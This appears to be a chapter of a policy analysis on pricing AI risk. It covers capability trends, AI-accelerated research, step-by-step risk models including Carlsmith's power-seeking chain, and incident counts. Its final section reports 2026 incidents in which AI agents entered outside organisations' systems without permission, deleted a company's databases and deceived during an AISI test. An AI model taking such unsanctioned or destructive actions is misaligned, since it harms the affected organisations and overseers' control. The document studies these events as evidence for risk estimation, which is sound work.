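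Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. The interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is nearly a year of progress at the 89-day doubling rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

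METR has since raised its upper limit on task length, in new results published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow about 100-fold in two years, but these figures are second-hand.

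The same update included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This supports an older criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that all of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, none involves working with or against other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR lists these limits itself. Witkin adds that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and he doubts that the graph is relevant to whether AI will replace workers or endanger humanity. If he means that the graph measures nothing, he goes too far, because a rise from under 4 minutes to over 5 hours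 on a fixed set of tasks is a real change even if the tasks are flawed.

Time horizons measured on ordinary work are shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, success rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The 50 percent horizon is therefore a few hours, perhaps a tenth of the working week reported for METR's suite. Success also varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

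Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The gap itself is hard to dispute, but its growth is less certain, because researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI itself warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

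### Epoch's index and a coefficient for compute

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each test a difficulty and each model a capability, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This lets researchers compare models that have no tests in common. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The scale is arbitrary, much like an IQ scale, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as one from 130 to 140.

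Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both figures appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Points per year are no use for a price on compute, which needs points per unit of compute. Cunningham and colleagues supply this by fitting the index against the logarithm of training compute:

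index ≈ constant + 6.5 × ln(compute)

Each doubling of compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. This response coefficient has the same form as climate sensitivity, with index points in place of degrees, and anyone with Epoch's data can check it.

It also fits the yearly trend fairly well. The team cites estimates that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, which should add 16 to 18 points. The observed rise is 14 to 16.4 points a year.

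The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute does not explain. They also have little data on the compute used for models released since 2024. Larger models tend to be newer and have better algorithms, which may account for some of the 4.5 points.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Any of these trends could steepen if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Economists describe this with a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Software efficiency doubles when a given level of capability requires half as much compute.

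Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles and produces r further doublings of efficiency. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next two take 8.5 months and 6 months when r is 2, or two years and four years when r is 0.5. When r is 1, every doubling takes a year.

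This is the closest formal parallel to the climate feedback f, which also has a threshold at 1. Geological evidence puts the climate below that threshold, but AI research has no comparable record of a feedback loop staying stable over a long time.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so

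r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

which is exactly on the dividing line.

AI does not yet do all the research, so the team needs two more factors to judge whether the loop sustains itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, stopped growing. Their condition is

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

If r is 1, each index point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so the upgrade would meet that threshold if it made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

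To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham's team compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. The team thinks the staff's figure is very likely too high, and so concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

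That conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper lists several estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency, and the table shows the recalculated threshold for each, assuming in every case that research effort triples each year.

| Growth in software efficiency | r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times a year | 1.1 | 13% |
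| 10 times a year | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10 times a year, the 9 percent is enough for the loop to sustain itself. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, since the first two cover only pretraining, but one defensible choice of input changes the conclusion about whether the loop sustains itself.

The gain per point is even less certain than r, and it has probably been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by releasing more data, such as how much they spend on running AI for their own research, which none has published.

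METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier.

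This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop matters. It does not show whether the loop would sustain itself, because Anthropic's other inputs also changed. The employees' figures are also weak evidence. Cunningham's team cites a 2025 study in which AI tools reduced software engineers' productivity.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone could also fit a sudden improvement in one model, with no change in the underlying pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but says that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. Critics of the climate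 damage study could download its data and find the error in the Uzbek figures, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the unpublished evidence in this way.

### Capability as an anchor

These measures do best on the third of the four tests for an anchor, which is whether evidence can rule values out. Three years of results rule out a standstill in AI capability.

Measured capability trends do less well on the criterion that the quantity be defined independently of any one model. A time horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, and an index point depends on a set of tests and a formula for combining them. Another group could choose an equally sensible set of tasks and get a different time horizon for the same AI.

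The lines of evidence are also less independent than those for climate sensitivity. METR's horizons and Epoch's index both show faster progress since 2024, but both rely mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. If these tests exaggerate general progress, both measures will exaggerate it. OpenAI's records of its own research, a different kind of evidence, point to much shorter horizons.

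Even perfect measures of capability would leave a gap in the price. The risk added by a unit of compute is a product:

added risk per unit of compute = (index points per unit of compute) × (added risk per index point)

The regression on Epoch's data gives a rough value for the first factor, but nobody has measured the second, the change in the probability of catastrophe per index point. If a doubling of compute adds 4.5 index points and each adds 0.001 percentage points to that probability, the doubling adds 0.0045 percentage points. If each index point adds 0.1 percentage points instead, the doubling adds 0.45, and the price is a hundred times higher. The capability data don't favour either value. The second factor could be negative over some range if better AI helped defenders more than attackers.

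Anthropic, which expects AI to transform its own research, warns in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control", but it too gives no estimate of the increase. Losses also may not rise smoothly with capability. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models losses that are zero below some critical level of a variable such as compute and very large above it, but assumes the threshold and does not estimate where it lies. If there is such a threshold, a steady trend in capability would give no warning of the jump in losses.

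### How a price would change the trend

The comparison with climate sensitivity is weakest on stability. The capability trend has continued partly because people have paid to continue it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that laboratories extrapolated the scaling laws and invested accordingly, so that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies compete over their scores on METR's chart and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to keep the line rising.

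People can also stop the trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown, and several of his competitors supported him. If they carried it out, the trend would slow for reasons unrelated to the technology.

A price on compute would also change the capability trend. That alone is no objection, since a carbon tax is meant to change emissions. But a carbon tax doesn't change climate sensitivity, because carbon dioxide absorbs the same radiation whatever it costs to emit. For AI to have an equivalent, a doubling of compute should still add about 4.5 index points after compute is taxed.

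There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The usual calculation assumes that algorithms and compute simply multiply:

capability = algorithms × compute

If a tax stopped training runs from growing, better algorithms would still add about 7 points a year, a little under half the present pace. But Cunningham and colleagues say this formula can't be right, because past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. They give an extreme alternative:

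capability = (algorithms or compute, whichever is smaller) × compute

In this case, once algorithms have caught up with compute, further improvements add nothing until compute grows again, so the same tax would eventually stop progress. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, and a regulator could not predict the tax's effect without knowing where.

Past data may not show how algorithms would change under a heavy tax on compute. Cunningham's team suggests that current algorithms are better suited to large training runs because developers expected to have more compute every year and had little reason to look for methods that work with less. A heavy tax would give them a reason. If they succeeded, each unit of compute would produce more capability than before, but the regulator would still be taxing it at a rate based on the old algorithms.

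## Step-by-step models from AI capability to loss

Capability data don't measure how much harm each gain in ability adds. Risk modellers try to work this out by describing a chain of events from a hazard to a loss and assigning a probability or rate to each step. Nuclear engineers developed the approach to estimate the chance of accidents that had not happened yet. Several groups have adapted it to AI, mainly for cyber-attacks and, in one well-known case, for loss of human control.

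### How engineers estimate accidents that have not happened

Engineers use event trees and fault trees to map how accidents can happen. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. These smaller failures, such as a dead pump or a stuck valve, are often common enough for engineers to count them.

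In a made-up example, a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails if the power supply fails, which has a probability of 0.75 percent, or if two pumps both fail, each with a probability of 5 percent:

chance that cooling fails ≈ 0.75% + (5% × 5%) = 1%

The engineer therefore calculates that the core melts about once in 100,000 years, without ever having seen it happen. But multiplying the two 5 percent failure probabilities assumes that the pumps fail independently. If half of all pump failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, both fail about 2.6 percent of the time, and a core melt becomes more than three times as likely.

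The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used such trees to analyse two American power stations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale application of both methods. The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

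In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The group thought the study's margins of error were "greatly understated". In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

The world's power reactors have run for nearly 20,000 reactor-years since the study, so at Rasmussen's rate there should have been about one core melt. There have been three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. If the rate was right, three or more accidents would happen by chance only about 8 percent of the time. The estimate was therefore probably too low, but more likely by a factor of a few than a factor of a hundred. The comparison is rough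 because the study covered American designs and Chernobyl's was very different.

Rasmussen's team did get an important part of the structure right. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a fault in the plant's water supply and a valve that stuck open, and became serious because operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. When a single event can disable several generators, multiplying their separate failure probabilities understates the risk that they all fail.

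### A ransomware attack in steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of cyber-attack. The project comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In one scenario, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, typically of about $100,000. The yearly loss from all such attacks is

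expected loss = gangs × attacks per gang × probability of success × damage per success

The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives criminals no useful help. Nobody keeps a register of gangs, so the team started with eight operators that rent out ransomware and assumed that these had 700 customers between them. One operator, LockBit, had about 190 at its peak. The team then assumed that about a third of the customers, rounded down to 200, were gangs of the right size. It judged that 40 percent of those attack companies of this size and that 40 percent of the remainder both steal and encrypt data. Finally, an industry survey suggested that 29 percent get in through a software flaw:

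200 × 40% × 40% × 29% ≈ 10 gangs

Some of these inputs are very rough. To estimate how many gangs both steal and encrypt data, the team collected published figures on related quantities, which ranged from 30 to 96 percent, and chose the easiest one to use. The team's 5th to 95th percentile range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40.

The team estimated the number of attacks per gang from how much work a gang can do. An average attack takes about five person-days, so six people could manage six a week. The team thought this was implausible for such a small group and halved it, which gives about 150 attacks a year. A calculation from historical data gave 350. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Ten gangs would then make 2,000 attempts a year. The total would be 75 if the number of gangs and the attacks per gang were both at the bottom of their ranges, and 20,000 if both were at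 the top.

An attack succeeds only if every essential step succeeds. The team defined the steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining entry and moving through a network. As an invented example, suppose an attack has six essential steps and each succeeds half the time. The attack then succeeds 1.6 percent of the time, and 2,000 attempts produce about 31 victims, or three per gang. That is close to LockBit's rate of about three victims a year per customer.

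If each success causes $300,000 of damage, also an invented figure, the yearly loss is about $9 million. If AI then raises the success rate of each step from 50 to 60 percent, the whole attack succeeds 4.7 percent of the time and the yearly loss triples to $28 million. That doesn't include damage from any new gangs or extra attempts.

### From test scores to a loss

To estimate how much AI helps, the team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them.

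It then asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that an AI could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty, and to estimate each factor for gangs with full access to that AI. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters and then answered again.

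A computer simulation combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times. Using one expert's values in each round makes sense because someone who expects AI to be very helpful at one step will often expect the same at the others.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| The AI's benchmark scores | Measured |
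| Difficulty of Cybench tasks | Measured, by the fastest human team's time |
| Difficulty of BountyBench tasks | Ranked by an AI model, with a partial check by an expert |
| Gangs, attacks and success rates without AI | Judged from incomplete records |
| Damage per attack without AI | Judged from incomplete records |
| How AI changes each of these factors | Judged by experts |

The answer depends largely on the last row of the table. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are no objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in any of these factors. Controlled studies could compare attackers with and without AI, but they are expensive, and nobody can run one on a future model.

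The team also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the same questions in the role of five security experts. For probabilities, its answers were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of gangs, its answers were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the AI's.

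Human experts worked on only this scenario, and the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight come from experts simulated by the AI model. In two of those eight, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that clumsy tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but the apparent fall was partly an effect of how the AI expressed its uncertainty. Its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI, which removed high values that had been pulling up the average.

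People also made odd errors. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard it was. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

A price based on this model would also be the same for a developer with strong safeguards as for one with none, because the model assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities. It leaves out any response by defenders as well. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that criminals get past the safeguards. That would lower the price for developers with good safeguards, but someone would have to estimate the factor too.

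Still, events can prove the model wrong, which gives it an advantage over an overall probability of doom. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appeared, that would be strong evidence against the model. One of their models predicts that each gang will launch many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they think security companies would notice the increase. The companies would still struggle to identify its cause, because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

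They also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, though he was checking figures for attacks without AI, where security experts have past cases to draw on.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying averages can go badly wrong when the same cause affects several steps. Return to the attack with six steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Suppose now that half the gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, and the other half are unskilled and succeed 10 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 percent, but the chance of completing all six is

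½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

This is 17 times the 1.6 percent that comes from multiplying the averages.

SaferAI tries to avoid this mistake by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In the example, a gang that has completed the first step is probably skilled, so the right answer for the second step is 82 percent. An expert who misses this and says 50 percent will make the whole attack look far too unlikely.

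A Bayesian network is a more explicit solution. It is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which. Each point has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. The gang's skill would be one point, with arrows to all six steps. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities at the other points when there is new evidence, such as a report of a failed attack.

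But these tables grow quickly as causes are added. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them. SaferAI's models are simplified Bayesian networks. For example, they don't link the chance of success to the number of gangs, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted nuclear risk assessment to AI in a less precise way. Assessors go systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it is in a position to do and the areas of life it could affect. They then trace possible paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula is

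P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessors place their estimates in bands that span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision, but the bands are too wide to base a tax rate on. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000.

### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

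The best-known calculation of this kind for AI catastrophe is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered whether AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He broke this outcome into six steps and gave a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at an advanced level, at an affordable cost | 65% |
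| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of this AI seeks power in unintended ways and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The product doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by only about 15 percent of its value, for example from 40 to 46 percent or from 65 to 75 percent.

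Small errors compound in the same way. Suppose that each of the six probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. If they all lean one way, they multiply in full:

independent errors: 1.5^√6 ≈ 2.7

errors that all lean one way: 1.5⁶ ≈ 11

If the errors in the steps are independent, an estimate of 5 percent has a range of about 2 to 14 percent. The true figure is 0.4 percent if every step is too high by a factor of 1.5, and 34 percent if every step is too low by the same factor. The upward change is proportionally smaller because no step can exceed 100 percent.

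Errors in the six numbers are likely to lean the same way, because one person estimated all of them and that person's general view of AI will affect most of them. Outside reviewers who put their own numbers on Carlsmith's steps reached totals from far below 1 percent to more than 70 percent. Using the same steps made it easier to see where they disagreed, but their totals were spread almost as widely as the answers in whole-outcome surveys.

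The number of steps can also affect the answer. Six steps at 90 percent each give an overall probability of 53 percent, and twelve give 28 percent. Someone who splits a step in two should give each half a higher probability, so that the product stays the same. But people reluctant to say 98 or 99 percent will get a lower overall probability every time they split a step. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, and including them would raise the overall probability.

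Carlsmith's 5 percent is a level of risk, so a price would also require an estimate of how much another training run changes each step. Luca Righetti and John Halstead have published estimates closer to this form. Murray and colleagues describe one of how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI increased the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. This is a response coefficient for a catastrophe. Researchers could measure its input in a laboratory trial, but the resulting rise in risk is still a matter of judgement.

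A chain also cannot represent feedback, such as AI helping to build and supervise its successors. A 2026 model of that process by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, can end in either safety or loss of control, depending on which values its inputs take within the ranges its developers consider plausible.

### Events that nobody has listed

All these methods start from a list of harmful events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a list is harder to write for AI than for climate change or medicine. Climate scientists can name and measure the harms they are looking for, such as higher temperatures, rising seas and extinct species. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Many possible AI disasters are not on anyone's list, so nobody can give them a probability.

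The contrast is a little too sharp, because carbon price models leave out conflict, migration and most tipping points, and climate change could also cause disasters that nobody has thought of. But researchers at least know about the first three omissions and can work on adding them.

Carpenter's team starts with a standard formula from insurance:

total loss up to time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes happen at random at a steady average rate, and in this basic version the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often they happen. The expected yearly loss is then the rate multiplied by the average loss. To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how large the losses could be, and therefore what could go wrong.

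The team proposes pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters, who set prices for risks. The writers would describe possible AI catastrophes in detail, and the underwriters would estimate each one's likelihood and cost. The two groups would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly. Over time, this would identify events that have not yet happened and that nobody had previously imagined.

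The template for this is an exercise that American insurers carry out under a federal terrorism insurance programme. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the amount of explosive and the wind conditions fixed. Each insurer estimates what it would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating losses, because insurers know which buildings and workers they cover near that street corner. But in it, they assume the attack happens and estimate only the damage. For AI, underwriters would also have to estimate the probability, and their experience with other risks gives them no obvious way to do that.

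Scenario writing also creates problems for a price. If the price is the sum of expected losses from the listed scenarios, it rises whenever the writers add one, even if AI has become no more dangerous. If scenarios overlap, the sum counts some losses twice. A vivid scenario may also seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as described. Carpenter's team expects the opposite effect in some cases, because working out an implausible disaster in detail can show how unlikely it is. That is also possible, and keeping the writers and underwriters apart should help, but nobody has yet tested the process on AI to see which effect is stronger.

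The best argument for the proposal is that counting only past events is worse, because it gives a probability of zero to everything that has not happened. An analyst who imagines twenty new disasters and gets their probabilities roughly right will still miss others, but will have a better estimate.

### Judgement in smaller pieces

Some developers have already promised to do this kind of modelling. They signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, agreeing to model the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that researchers don't agree on what they are.

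Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts left basic questions open, including what data to use, how to structure a model, when to combine several models, and how finely to divide a scenario. They also left open how to collect judgements, how to check and update a model, and who should build and oversee it. Murray and Wisakanto, who have built models described above, both co-wrote the paper.

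*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine estimated probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Engineers can give such guarantees when they designed a machine's parts and therefore know how it works. AI developers mostly can't, because training shapes a model's inner workings and nobody fully understands them.

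Breaking a risk into steps therefore lets evidence replace some of the judgement, but not all of it. For example, a survey can estimate the share of ransomware gangs that enter through a software flaw, and a better survey would improve the estimate. Much of the remaining judgement moves into the design of the model, where it is harder to see. Modellers have to decide which steps are essential, which are independent and which disasters to include, and these decisions can change the result as much as any single probability.

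Climate scientists also split their problem into parts and use judgement to estimate some of them, but they can check the sum of the feedbacks against evidence from the last ice age and the warm Pliocene. SaferAI can make a similar check for ransomware, because victims, insurers and the police record at least some of the losses. With enough years of data, such a model could support a price on AI's contribution to cybercrime. Nobody can compare the product of Carlsmith's six steps with an observed rate of AI catastrophes, so it remains an elicited probability, even though he shows how he reached it.

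## Incidents, past disasters and insurance as a source of frequencies

Car insurers set prices by counting accidents rather than asking people how dangerous driving seems. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are none to count. Astronomers also have no recorded asteroid impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide, yet they have a usable estimate of how often one occurs. If their method worked for AI, a price could be based on a record of smaller events instead of elicited probabilities.

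### How astronomers count impacts

Astronomers work mainly from the asteroids they can see. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) gives the calculation:

impacts per year = yearly chance that one asteroid hits the Earth × number of asteroids of that size

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports a simulation of five million asteroids on orbits that come near the Earth. Three hit the Earth, which gives each asteroid a chance of about 4 in a billion per year. There are an estimated 23,000 such asteroids roughly 140 metres across or larger, of which telescopes have found about 47 percent. Multiplying the chance per asteroid by this total gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years, or one every 11,000 years. If only two simulated asteroids had hit, the estimate would have been a third lower. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model based on a decade of telescope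 observations, implies about half the rate calculated from the three hits.

The table combines these figures with others from *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a later version of that model.

| Size of asteroid | Impacts per million years | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 m | 25,000 to 100,000 | 10 to 40 years |
| Over 140 m | 46 to 91 | 11,000 to 22,000 years |
| Over 1 km | 1.5 to 1.7 | about 600,000 years |
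| Over 5 km | 0.016 to 0.032 | 30 to 60 million years |

The range in the top row comes from two methods. Observed fireballs imply an impact every 10 years, and the model implies one about every 40 years.

Impact frequency falls with asteroid size roughly as a power law, so each doubling of size divides the frequency by about the same number. But a power law through NEOMOD 2's rate at 140 metres and the rate at 1 km predicts about 100 impacts per billion years by asteroids over 5 km, which is three to six times the estimate in the table. An extrapolation can therefore be wrong by that much even in a well-studied physical system.

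Astronomers also need to know what size of impact would cause a global catastrophe. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, researchers can estimate this by using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and destroy agriculture.

The estimated impact rate has also been stable, with recent estimates broadly similar to one from 1958, although astronomers have found many more asteroids since then. The 2025 paper calls the undiscovered asteroids "known unknowns", because their orbits probably resemble those of the asteroids already found.

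To do the same for AI, researchers would need a common scale of severity in place of size. They would also need a complete count of incidents, or at least an estimate of how many are missing. Small and large events would have to come from the same process, because otherwise researchers could not use the small ones to estimate how often large ones happen.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, repeatedly acted on real systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that during a test its models had reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three similar incidents. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

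The best-documented case comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Date | Event | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| April | An agent in ordinary use at a software company, PocketOS, deleted its databases | Loss of live data and backups |
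| From April, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests | Unauthorised access |
| Disclosed 21 July | OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a test | Unauthorised access, including to accounts on other services |
| 25–28 July | Agents in AISI's test took 19 unsanctioned actions | Limited effects, no evidence of real harm |

None of these disclosures gives a loss in money or lives, so the events can't yet be compared on a common scale. An economist could try to estimate a cost for each, but the test cases are concerning mostly because of what the agents might have done, which has no market price.

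The count also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April, but the company found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". They might reflect a sudden increase in such behaviour or in efforts to find it. Astronomers know roughly what share of the larger asteroids they have yet to find (about half), but nobody has a similar figure for AI incidents.

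Even a complete record would not settle what counts as one event. AISI's test produced 19 actions in 10 runs, but AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The runs were not independent either, because some later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. The test could be counted as 19 events, 10 events or one, depending on the unit.

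People also disagree about whether small AI incidents and a catastrophe would have the same cause. AISI reports that the deception in its test arose as a by-product of pursuing a task, without any instruction to deceive. People who fear a loss of control have long predicted this mechanism, so the test is some evidence for their view. But AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and a human reviewer blocked the most serious attempt. A catastrophe would require AI that people could not stop, which the incidents don't show.

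In Perrier's threshold model, the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance that a variable such as compute crosses its critical level. If AI risk works this way, researchers could learn more from tracking that variable than from counting small accidents, but they would first have to identify it.

### From a rate in a test to a rate in the world

AISI's figures do give a rate, since 10 of 122 runs is 8.2 percent. If the runs had been independent, the 95 percent range would be about 4.5 to 14 percent. The average hides large differences between models:

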